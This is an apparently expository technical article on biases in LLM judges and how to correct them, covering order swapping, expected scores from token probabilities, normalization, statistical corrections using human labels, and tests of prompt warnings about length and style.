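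This works because nearly every pair has at least one order in which the judge always gives the same verdict. Across the three judges and five datasets, only 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs had no such order. In a pair with q = 2 and b = 3, the judge picks X more than 99% of the time when X is first. When X is second, quality still favors X but position favors the other answer, and the judge picks X about 27% of the time. The early rounds will probably be split, but eventually the judge picks X in both orders, which breaks the tie.

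The method matched the accuracy of 24 fixed calls per pair while using 81% fewer calls on average. The average ranged from 3.1 to 9.4 calls, depending on the judge and the task. Another version also collects the judge's stated confidence in each verdict. If the judge is much more confident when it picks one answer than when it picks the other, a clear majority is expected, so this version allows fewer rounds before declaring a tie. It used 87% fewer calls than the fixed 24, with slightly lower accuracy. Both versions were clearly more accurate than a single swap, but they used more than the two calls a swap takes.

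Early stopping is riskier when two answers are equally good. With q = 0 and b = 3, the judge would pick a winner at random within 24 calls about two-thirds of the time. The experiments would not have exposed this problem because every pair had a known better item.

### More than two answers, and other things with an order

With three or more answers in one prompt, a single swap no longer puts every answer in every position. Trying every order takes 6 calls for three answers and 120 for five, while rotating the list takes only 3 and 5. For three answers, the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY place each answer once in each position, so any fixed bonus for a position benefits all three equally. However, Y still comes directly after X in two of the three orders. Adding the reversed orders helps balance which answer follows which.

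Shi and colleagues tested four judges on lists of three answers, rotating the order of the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's consistency fell from 0.82 with two answers to 0.67 with three, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 0.70 to 0.34. Some decline is natural, because the same answer has to win in three orders instead of two.

A judge can also be biased toward a label. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases under the standard prompt. When they renamed the assistants, that fell to 11%, and the share favouring the second answer rose from 0% to 29%. They concluded that Claude-v1 was biased toward the name "Assistant A". GPT-4's results barely changed. Swapping the answers cancels this label bias along with position bias if the label "Assistant A" stays with the first position. If each answer keeps its label when it moves, the swap doesn't cancel the label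 bias.

Pointwise judges, which score one answer at a time, can also have position bias. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues studied prompts that describe what each score from 1 to 5 means. The judge is in effect choosing from a list, and it may favor options near the top or bottom. They listed the scores in ten orders, five rotations and five reversed rotations, so that each score appeared twice in every position. An unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B picked the top option 28% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B picked the bottom one 31% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

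Averaging over the ten orders brought scores closer to human ratings than ten calls in the usual order did in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the gain and five gave 87%, while repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%.

The choice of order also changed which answer ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. Not all of this is bias, since even the nearly unbiased GPT-OSS-120B changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts. Small shifts can easily reorder answers with similar scores.

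When one prompt asks for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found a significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. Moving a criterion changed its average score by as much as 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Shuffling the score descriptions doesn't fix this, so the criteria need shuffling too.

### Why length and style bias remain

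Swapping works because an answer's position changes between the two calls. Its length and formatting don't. If l is the judge's preference for X because of its length or style, the log-odds become

X first: q + l + b

X second: q + l − b

Average: q + l

Suppose X is longer but worse, with q = −0.5, l = 2 and b = 1. The log-odds for X are 2.5 in one order and 0.5 in the other, so the judge picks the worse answer both times. Because the two verdicts agree, neither the tie rule nor averaging reveals the error.

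Self-preference survives order swapping for the same reason. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which two model families each supply one judge and one of the systems being compared. If each judge picks each system half the time, the systems might be equally good and the judges fair. Or one system might be better, with its own family's judge marking it down and the other judge favouring its own family by the same amount. Both explanations predict the same verdicts in both orders, so distinguishing them would take a judge from a third family rather than more swapping.

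## Do token probabilities and normalization give better scores?

A judge's token probabilities usually give a better score than the single number it prints, mainly because they separate answers that would otherwise tie. Normalization makes scores from different judges or prompts easier to compare. Neither removes a preference for length, style or the judge's own model family.

### Reading the probabilities behind a score

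A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. At the point where a judge prints its score, those probabilities show how close the other scores came. To turn them into an expected score, a developer can:

1. Find the token in the output that holds the score.
2. Read the log-probability of each valid score at that position and convert it to a probability.
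3. Divide each probability by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Multiply each score by its probability and add up the results.

Suppose a judge scores two answers on a scale from 1 to 5. For the first, it assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to the scores 3, 4 and 5, so the expected score is 0.3 + 2.0 + 2.0 = 4.3. For the second, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the expected score is 3.8. The most likely score, or mode, is 4 for both, so the printed scores would tie.

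The third step matters because some probability goes to tokens that aren't scores. If 20% goes to those tokens, the first answer's raw probabilities are 0.08, 0.40 and 0.32, and adding up the products without dividing gives 3.44 instead of 4.3.

G-Eval (2023) was an early method for grading generated text with expected scores. According to Hsiao's (2026) *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, G-Eval used them because printed scores cluster on a few whole numbers, which weakens their correlation with human ratings.

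The score token can be hard to identify because an explanation may contain other digits, as in "Step 2". The method in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) looks for a digit after "Score:", then for one near the word "score" or "rating", and finally takes the last valid digit in the output. A manual check of 300 outputs found no mistakes. One judge's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, so any score missing from that list received a probability of 0.00001.

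The same approach works for yes-or-no verdicts. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) add up the probabilities of all tokens that mean yes and divide by the total probability of the yes and no tokens. A judge would usually print "yes" at both 0.95 and 0.55, but the second verdict is less certain, so a reviewer can check it first.

### How much the expected score helps

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean of the judge's distribution with its mode. They tested four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench, with pointwise scores, with scores for two answers in one prompt, and with a direct choice between two answers. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. These are the pointwise results on RewardBench, with and without a short written explanation before the score:

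| Judge | Mode, with explanation | Mean, with explanation | Mode, score only | Mean, score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Ties explain nearly all of the difference. When GPT-4o scored answers without giving an explanation, the modes tied on 17% of the comparisons, and the benchmark counts a tie as half right. Comparing the means identified the better answer on 72% of those ties. This adds about 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 points, close to the 4-point gain in the table. When the modes didn't tie, the two methods were about equally accurate.

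Asking for scores from 1 to 99 didn't reduce ties in the printed scores. GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 20% of comparisons, slightly more than on the coarser scale, partly because judges favor round numbers. In one test, multiples of 5 received an average probability of 0.036 each, and the numbers next to them received 0.002. Rounding the mean to the nearest whole number worked better on the finer scale, with ties on 3% of comparisons.

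When a judge chooses directly between two answers, most of the benefit comes from averaging the probabilities over both orders before picking a winner. Averaging raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1% when the model could also declare a tie. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 88.1% to 88.4%.

### Why written reasoning shrinks the gain

Writing an explanation before the score narrows the judge's distribution over scores. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise scores on RewardBench was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. If the judge has just written that an answer "contains a serious error", it will almost certainly give a low score. It might have written a more favorable explanation on another run, but the probabilities at the score token no longer reflect that possibility. The mean is then close to the mode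 and adds little information.

On average, dropping the explanation raised the pointwise accuracy of the mean by 6.5 points and that of the mode by 1.4. But smaller models relied on the explanation when choosing directly between two answers. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus 2 7B on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried only one explanation prompt per setting and no models trained for long reasoning, so these results may not apply to current reasoning models.

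### When scores and comparisons contradict each other

A judge can give answer A a higher score than answer B and still pick B when it compares them directly. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. It counted a conflict whenever the scores and the pairwise verdict disagreed, including when only one of them was a tie. It also counted violations of transitivity, such as when A beats B and B beats C but A doesn't beat C, or when A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C don't tie.

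For pointwise judging, TrustJudge has the judge score answers on a 100-point scale, computes the expected score and converts it back to the original scale. For pairwise judging, it adds the probability of each outcome (win, tie or loss) across both answer orders and picks the most likely one. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, conflicts fell from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs, and the share of five-answer groups with a transitivity violation fell from 15.2% to 4.4%.

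Most of the first improvement comes simply from using an expected score, since a simpler G-Eval-style version already cut conflicts to 15.8%. TrustJudge's normalization is also questionable. The published formula exponentiates the probabilities before normalizing them, so scores with zero probability still receive weight. Applied literally to the first example above, on the 5-point scale, it gives about 3.3 instead of 4.3. Dividing the original probabilities by their sum avoids this.

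The drop in transitivity violations is partly due to how the baseline handles ties. It records a tie whenever the two orders give different verdicts, and Wang, Song and colleagues trace most violations to ties. As in the earlier example of three systems, a position-biased judge may tie neighboring answers but still prefer the best to the worst. These verdicts count as a violation even though they fit a sensible ranking.

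Fewer contradictions don't guarantee more accurate verdicts, because a judge that favors long answers in both formats never contradicts itself. Accuracy did improve, but by less. Agreement with the reference verdicts rose from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o.

### Token confidence and stated confidence

A developer can also ask the judge to state its confidence, for example as a number from 0 to 100. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's stated confidence can be well calibrated while its token probabilities are poorly calibrated, or vice versa. The difference matters when a developer uses confidence to decide which verdicts people should review, or to weight rewards in training.

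In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used 490 pairs of answers to compare token probabilities with probabilities the judge stated. Most token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, and they were badly overconfident. Where they gave answer A an average 98% chance of being better, A was better only 61% of the time. Where the judge stated an average of 88%, A was better 76% of the time. The average error across five probability ranges was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. Stated probabilities had problems too, since A won less often when they were between 0.6 and 0.8 than when they were between 0.4 and 0.6.

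These were choices between two answers, so the result doesn't directly contradict the gains from using expected scores in pointwise grading. Overconfident probabilities can still rank answers correctly. They stop being useful when they are so close to 0 and 1 that the expected score is practically the same as the printed one.

*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found this kind of saturation in judges that wrote an analysis and a verdict in JSON. For GPT-4.1-mini, at least 99.4% of the verdict's token probabilities were above 0.999. For three small Qwen3.5 judges, the probabilities tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones. The written analysis probably contributes, as it does with pointwise scores.

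Yet token probabilities separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than stated confidence did on three of the company's own criteria, and worse on a fourth. For judging whether a skill was relevant, a correct verdict had higher confidence than an incorrect one 84% of the time with token probabilities and 61% with stated confidence. The fourth criterion was spotting exaggerated promises, where the figures were 60% with token probabilities and 74% with stated confidence.

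Stated confidence may work better with newer models. Hsiao tested four GPT models on news summaries, comparing G-Eval with a prompt that asks for a true-or-false verdict and a confidence level. The prompt also warns the judge that it has been overconfident and has it argue both sides first. On subjective criteria, G-Eval held up better with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while stated confidence held up better with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of stated confidence, because G-Eval asks for a rating instead of a true-or-false verdict.

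In a separate test of ten models on factual accuracy, the warning improved calibration more than any other part of the prompt. The full prompt lowered the older models' accuracy by 1.8 points on average and raised the newer models' accuracy by 0.7.

### Normalizing across judges and prompts

Expected scores still depend on how generous a judge is. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge both score answers X, Y and Z on a scale from 1 to 10:

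| | Lenient judge (X, Y, Z) | Strict judge (X, Y, Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 7, 8, 9 | 2, 3, 7 |
| Centered | −1, 0, 1 | −2, −1, 3 |
| Standardized | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −0.93, −0.46, 1.39 |
| Ranked, lowest first | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

Centering subtracts each judge's average from its scores, 8 for the lenient judge and 4 for the strict one. This removes the difference in generosity, but also any information about how good the whole set of answers is. If the two judges had scored different sets, both sets would average zero after centering, even if one was much better. To compare the sets, the developer needs some answers that both judges have scored.

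Standardizing also divides by the standard deviation, which gives each judge's scores the same spread. Otherwise, a judge with widely spread scores counts for more in an average. If the lenient judge gives P a 9 and Q an 8, while the strict judge gives P a 3 and Q a 7, the raw averages are 6 and 7.5, and the strict judge decides the result. After standardizing these two scores per judge, P and Q tie. But standardizing also discards how large each judge's differences were, so it can magnify small random variations when a judge finds all the answers nearly equal.

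Ranking keeps only the order. This limits the effect of extreme scores, but it also loses the information that the strict judge scored Z far above Y and Y barely above X.

The same methods work within each prompt, where they remove the effect of some prompts getting higher scores than others. This effect can be large. In Landesberg's main test, a judge scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and 74% of the variance in its scores was between prompts. The correlation with the reference scores fell from 0.47 to 0.27 after centering within each prompt. Compared with choosing at random, picking the judge's top answer gained only 21% of what perfect selection would have gained.

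Centering reveals this weakness but doesn't fix it. Subtracting the same number from the score of every answer to a prompt can't change which answer wins, and neither can any other rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. Rescaling scores this way to fit reference labels improved their overall correlation with those labels but didn't improve the judges' choices. A correction based on human labels can therefore make average scores more accurate without helping the judge pick the best answer.

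### A finer score can still be biased

In the first example, the expected scores were 4.3 and 3.8. Suppose the answers are equally good and the first scores higher only because the judge favors markdown. The printed scores correctly tie at 4 because rounding hides the bias, but the expected scores rank the formatted answer higher. The expected score is the mean of the judge's distribution, so if length or style shifts that distribution, the score shifts too.

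Normalization doesn't remove this kind of bias either. Centering cancels a bonus only if every answer gets it, and standardizing only rescales any other bonus.

Wang, Zhang and Choi also tested GPT-4o on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose answers vary in length and formatting. The judge ranked several answers at once, and its best accuracy was 69.9% with the mode and 69.4% with the mean. This is weak evidence about style bias, because using the mean barely changed list-ranking accuracy on the other datasets either.

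### When the interface hides the probabilities

Many commercial interfaces don't return token probabilities. According to Hsiao, Claude models have never offered them, and Google withdrew them starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return probabilities for up to 20 tokens per position, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most 5, and only in some configurations. For GPT-5.4, Qi and colleagues report that the developer has to turn reasoning off. A five-token limit can cut off part of the score distribution on a 9-point or 100-point scale.

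Without token probabilities, a developer can estimate the expected score by sampling several scores at a nonzero temperature and averaging them. In the example with expected scores of 4.3 and 3.8, averaging eight samples per answer would put the two in the right order about 92% of the time. This costs more than reading the probabilities from one call. However, if the judge writes a new explanation each time, the average also reflects variation in its scores between explanations, which the probabilities from a single call don't reflect.

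## Can a small set of human labels correct the judge?

A few hundred human labels can correct an average, such as the share of a model's answers that a judge passes, but they don't show which individual verdicts are wrong. Correcting those verdicts requires information about each answer and, in the experiments so far, usually thousands of labels.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge marks each answer as correct or incorrect, and human graders supply the true labels. The judge's sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that it passes. Its specificity is the share of truly incorrect answers that it fails. If θ is the true pass rate, the judge's observed pass rate p combines the correct answers it rightly passes with the incorrect ones it wrongly passes:

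p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed pass rate of 0.60, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, the true rate is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. Of 100 answers, the judge passes 45 of the 50 correct ones and 15 of the 50 incorrect ones.

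*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to LLM judges. A judge with the error rates above overstates any true pass rate below 75% and understates any higher one. It also shrinks the differences between pass rates, so true rates of 50% and 60% appear as 60% and 66%.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and incorrect answers equally often. Because the correction divides by J, a weaker judge makes the sampling error in the estimate larger.

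### How uncertain the corrected rate is

If the judge in the example grades 1,000 answers, the usual 95% interval around its raw pass rate is 60% plus or minus 3 points, which excludes the true rate of 50%. A valid interval also has to include the uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the variance that Lee and colleagues use is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

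where n is the number of answers the judge grades, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the human-labelled set. With 100 of each, the corrected rate is 50% plus or minus 10 points.

Lee and colleagues tested their intervals on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two anonymous answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the 95% intervals for six models contained each model's true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. The intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

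Human graders could instead have labelled 200 random answers and reported the average, without using a judge. In the example, that gives a margin of about 7 points, compared with 10 points for the corrected judge. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the Rogan-Gladen correction to be more precise than human labels alone. Just above that threshold, it is more precise only for true rates near 50%, while at 90% it is more precise for true rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

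### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference usually makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the human average on a labelled sample and uses the judge to adjust for how that sample differs from the rest:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the rest − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose people pass 51% of 200 labelled answers, while the judge passes 62% of the same 200 and 60% of 1,000 others. Going by the judge, the labelled answers seem slightly better than the rest, so the estimate should come down. With λ = 1, the estimate is 51 − (62 − 60) = 49%.

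The weight λ controls how much the judge's labels affect the estimate. The PPI++ version chooses λ to minimize the variance. If the judge is useless, λ approaches zero and the estimate approaches the average of the human labels. In the running example, the best λ is about 0.5 and the margin of error is about 6 points, compared with 7 for human labels alone and 10 for Rogan-Gladen. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions under which estimators of this kind have strictly lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen type.

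### Why the savings are limited

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many labels a judge can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, each human label can do the work of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many answers the judge grades. In the running example ρ² is 0.375, so 200 labels are worth at most 320.

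They then proved that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more capable than the model it judges, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels a developer needs. Here, "no more capable" means that the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are correct. The proof also assumes pass-or-fail scores, randomly sampled labels and an unbiased estimator that uses only the scores and doesn't model how they depend on the prompt.

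A judge that often agrees with people may still not double the value of the human labels. Suppose 90 of a model's 100 answers are correct and the judge agrees with people on 90 of the 100. If it catches all 10 bad answers but also fails 10 good ones, 100 labels are worth up to 180. If it fails 5 good answers and passes 5 bad ones, its overall pass rate is exactly right, but the labels are worth only about 125.

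Dorner and colleagues found that the best possible gain stayed below two on MT-Bench and in nearly every case on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The exceptions were strong judges grading the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using token probabilities instead of all-or-nothing verdicts raised the gain, but it was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could raise the maximum to a factor of four. A developer can also be selective about which items people label. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a test of whether an updated model is worse than its predecessor. People label only items on which the two versions disagree, because the others don't affect the difference in accuracy. A judge helps choose which disagreements to label, but each one has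 a minimum chance of being chosen. A biased judge can therefore waste labels, but it doesn't invalidate the result.

### Why the individual verdicts don't improve

In the running example, the correction shows that 50 of the 100 answers are correct, but the judge passed 60. It doesn't show which 15 of those 60 are wrong. A developer could use the labels to give each answer a probability of being correct, 75% for a pass and 12.5% for a fail. Every passed answer would get the same 75%, so the ranking of the answers wouldn't change.

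Finer scores have the same problem if a single increasing curve converts them all, as in Landesberg's rescaling experiments. In pairwise judging, such a curve can move the point at which the judge's preference switches from one answer to the other, which may cancel a uniform position bias. But it can't raise one score of 60% and lower another score of 60%. If the judge overrates long answers, the correction has to depend on length as well as score.

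### Calibrating within groups

Multicalibration corrects a judge's confidence within groups of comparisons as well as overall. A judge is calibrated overall if, among all comparisons where it is 60% confident in the first answer, people prefer that answer 60% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. But that 60% could be the average of two equally large groups, with people preferring the first answer 45% of the time when it is much longer and 75% of the time otherwise. Multicalibration would change the judge's confidence to 45% in the first group and 75% in the second, so the judge would now pick the second answer when the first is much longer.

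*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) turns this idea into a method called CaLLM. It treats each bias as a group of comparisons, such as those in which the first answer is longer or comes from the judge's own model family. It measures the bias for a group as the largest gap, across bands of confidence, between the judge's average confidence and the rate at which people prefer the first answer.

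The procedure is:

1. Ask the judge once for its confidence that the first answer is better.
2. Convert both answers to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and subtract one from the other. Compress the result to a few dimensions.
3. Use human-labelled comparisons to search these numbers and the confidence score for groups in which the judge is systematically wrong.
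4. Adjust the confidence for those groups, and apply the same adjustments to new comparisons.

CaLLM can find groups that nobody has named, but only if the embeddings contain enough information about the group or about the judge's errors. Naming a bias means adding a variable that records group membership directly, such as which answer is longer. This removes the terms in the theoretical bound on the remaining bias that come from inferring the group. The bound is still weaker for rare groups.

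The experiments used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, on five datasets. Each fifth of a dataset was used once for testing, with the other four-fifths used for fitting. The table compares CaLLM with Platt scaling, which fits a single curve to the confidence scores using the same labels. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes most heavily, and lower is better.

| Dataset | Labelled pairs for fitting | Accuracy: raw / Platt / CaLLM | Log loss: raw / Platt / CaLLM |
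|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | about 570 | 79% / 80% / 81% | 0.49 / 0.43 / 0.41 |
| RewardBench | about 2,400 | 86% / 88% / 93% | 0.36 / 0.30 / 0.21 |
| PPE (user votes) | about 8,200 | 64% / 65% / 67% | 0.74 / 0.63 / 0.61 |
| Chatbot Arena | about 43,000 | 63% / 65% / 68% | 0.76 / 0.64 / 0.60 |
| PKU (safety prompts, rated for helpfulness) | about 59,000 | 63% / 64% / 69% | 0.73 / 0.63 / 0.57 |

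On average, CaLLM raised accuracy by about 4.6 points and cut log loss by about 24%. Platt scaling alone cut log loss by about 15%, so more than half of that reduction came from fixing the judge's general overconfidence. Most of the accuracy gain came from the group-specific corrections.

CaLLM reduced calibration error by a median of 64% for position groups, 60% for length groups and 46% for model family. The best reductions from methods such as order swapping and length adjustment were 36%, 22% and 31%, respectively. Naming the groups cut the length error by roughly another third. On the PKU data, CaLLM cut the length error from 22.5% to 5.6%, and naming the length groups brought it down to 2.8%.

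The benefits were much smaller with few labels. On MT-Bench, the position error fell only from 15.9% to 13.4%, and another method matched CaLLM's accuracy. On RewardBench, CaLLM left more position error than averaging both answer orders until the position groups were named.

With tens of thousands of labels, the correction can learn from the embeddings what kinds of answers people like, including qualities the judge missed, so some of the accuracy gain may not come from removing bias. The correction also learns the voters' biases. If voters prefer the longer of two equally good answers, a judge calibrated to their votes will too.

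### When the judged models change

All of these corrections depend on labels on answers like the ones being judged. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works if the true pass rate changes, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a new model's true rate is 80%. The judge from the running example passes 78% of its answers, and the formula correctly returns 80%. Simple prediction-powered inference with the old labels would subtract the old 10-point error and return 68%.

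However, sensitivity and specificity often change. Suppose the new model's true rate is again 50%, but its mistakes are longer and more persuasive, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.50. The judge then passes 70% of the answers, and the old correction estimates the true rate at 67%.

A model can also become harder to judge by getting better. Dorner and colleagues consider a judge that grades yes-or-no questions against its own answers. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions, model A is right on those 80 plus 5 more, and model B is right on those 80 plus 15 more. The judge marks each extra correct answer as wrong and accepts the mistakes it shares with the models. It therefore gives model A 95 and model B 85, when their true scores are 85 and 95.

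Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the effect of reusing labels across models. Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge | −4.6 | −12.7 |
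| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels for each model | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. A correction that uses one J for both models divides the raw difference by J, so it can enlarge a wrong difference but never reverse its sign. Here it gave −12.7 / 0.38, or about −33 points, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19, which made the wrong result look conclusive. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections for each model gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ got the direction right but made the difference three times too large.

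Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, both with confidence intervals. A large difference is a reason not to share labels, but sharing can mislead even when the difference is small. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when there was practically none. Checking J also requires some labels from every model, which reduces the number of labels that sharing saves.

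*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) partly addresses this by estimating the judge's error rates together with the pass rate and letting those error rates differ between kinds of output. That helps only if the human labels cover the kinds of output the new model produces. The CaLLM experiments don't show whether a correction works for a new model, because they used separate prompts for fitting and testing but not separate models to write the answers. Fresh labels matter even more when the judge supplies a training reward, since the model being trained changes with every update.

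## Does telling the judge to ignore length and style work?

Telling a judge to ignore length or formatting barely changes its verdicts. Similar warnings work better against cues that are easy to pick out, such as an invented citation or a claim that most people prefer one answer.

Developers often warn the judge about bias because a warning adds only a sentence or two to the prompt. Lukassen and colleagues used a warning about order and length. Other prompts include "do not favor longer responses" or an instruction not to take off marks for grammar or informal language.

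### What a fair test needs

An evaluator can test a warning about length by having the judge compare short and long versions of the same answer, with and without the warning. If the warning works, the long version's share of wins moves towards 50%. The same test works for formatting.

The evaluator also needs pairs in which one answer is better, including some where the better answer is the longer one. Suppose a judge is right on 60 of 100 pairs where the shorter answer is better and on 95 of 100 where the longer answer is better. After a warning about length, it is right on 80 and 75. A test with only the first kind of pair would show a gain of 20 points, but the judge still makes 45 mistakes across all 200 pairs.

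### Warnings about length, formatting and order

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, tested a warning about length on 500 mathematics problems. For each problem, the correct answer was a bare number, averaging 2 tokens, and the wrong one was a worked solution, averaging 139. Llama 3.1 70B picked the correct answer 56.2% of the time without a warning and 57.6% of the time when reminded that longer responses aren't necessarily better, a difference of seven problems.

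*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the length test on newer judges and also tested six other biases, with 500 items for each bias. The standard prompt already told the judge to avoid any potential bias, and the second prompt also named and described the specific bias. The table shows accuracy with the standard prompt, then with the specific warning. For position, it shows how often the verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped.

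| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0% → 95.2% | 95.0% → 94.4% | 76.4% → 75.4% |
| Formatting | 97.6% → 96.8% | 95.2% → 94.6% | 91.2% → 90.8% |
| Position | 87.4% → 85.6% | 80.0% → 83.9% | 83.7% → 86.4% |
| Positive tone | 86.4% → 90.8% | 86.2% → 86.0% | 78.9% → 81.2% |
| Confident wording | 99.0% → 99.0% | 92.4% → 96.0% | 92.8% → 96.4% |
| Majority claim | 95.4% → 96.8% | 88.4% → 89.0% | 90.2% → 95.8% |
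| Invented citation | 78.8% → 90.6% | 71.2% → 82.8% | 51.0% → 74.8% |

No judge's score on length or formatting changed by more than six items out of 500, and five of the six scores got worse. Claude and gpt-oss had little room to improve, but Gemma got about a quarter of the length items wrong with either prompt.

Warnings about order also do little. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, told five models to pay equal attention to every option, but this didn't make accuracy depend less on where the correct answer appeared. On pairs of answers, the average accuracy gap between the two positions rose from 4 points to 6. On chemistry questions with ten options, the gap between first and last place rose from 8 points to 9. Unlike a warning, order swapping doesn't depend on the judge following an instruction.

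Two other studies included a warning in every run, so they show how much bias remains but not whether the warning reduced it. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) altered one model's answers in several ways and had GPT-4o-mini judge each version against a fixed competitor. The prompt said not to favor longer responses and listed conciseness as a criterion. Compressing the answers still lowered the model's score by 63%, and a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. Changing an important fact in each answer lowered it by only 13%. Compression may have removed some useful explanation, although the model that rewrote the answers was told to keep every factual claim.

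The other study, *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026), had two models grade student answers out of 10 and instructed them not to penalize grammar, writing style or informal language. Rewriting 20 essays informally with the same content still lowered their scores by an average of 1.90 points with Llama 3.3 70B and 1.20 with Qwen 2.5 72B. Phrasing typical of non-native speakers lowered scores by an average of 1.35 and 0.90 points, respectively. In mathematics and programming, where the grader can check the result, only one of the 12 combinations of model, subject and writing style showed a statistically significant penalty.

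### Warnings about citations and majority opinion

The largest gains in the table, about 12 to 24 points, came from warning judges about invented citations. In one item, the question is what happens if a phone charges past 100%. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens, while the wrong one cites a made-up 2021 paper documenting phones dying.

A citation is easier to discount than length because the judge can find it in the text and ignore it. But this test has the weakness described earlier. Only wrong answers have citations, so a judge that always rejected the answer with a citation would score 100%. Some of the gain could be a new bias against citations, which would make the judge less accurate when a correct answer cites a real source.

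Whether it helps to tell judges to resist social influence depends on the task and the type of influence. When Wang and colleagues falsely stated that most people preferred the worse answer, five models' average accuracy on one set of preference pairs fell to 47%. A system prompt with this instruction brought it back to 66%, about where it had been without the false claim. On chemistry questions, the same prompt changed accuracy from 50% to 48%. Against false appeals to authority, the prompt raised accuracy on chemistry from 39% to 53% but hardly helped on the preference pairs.

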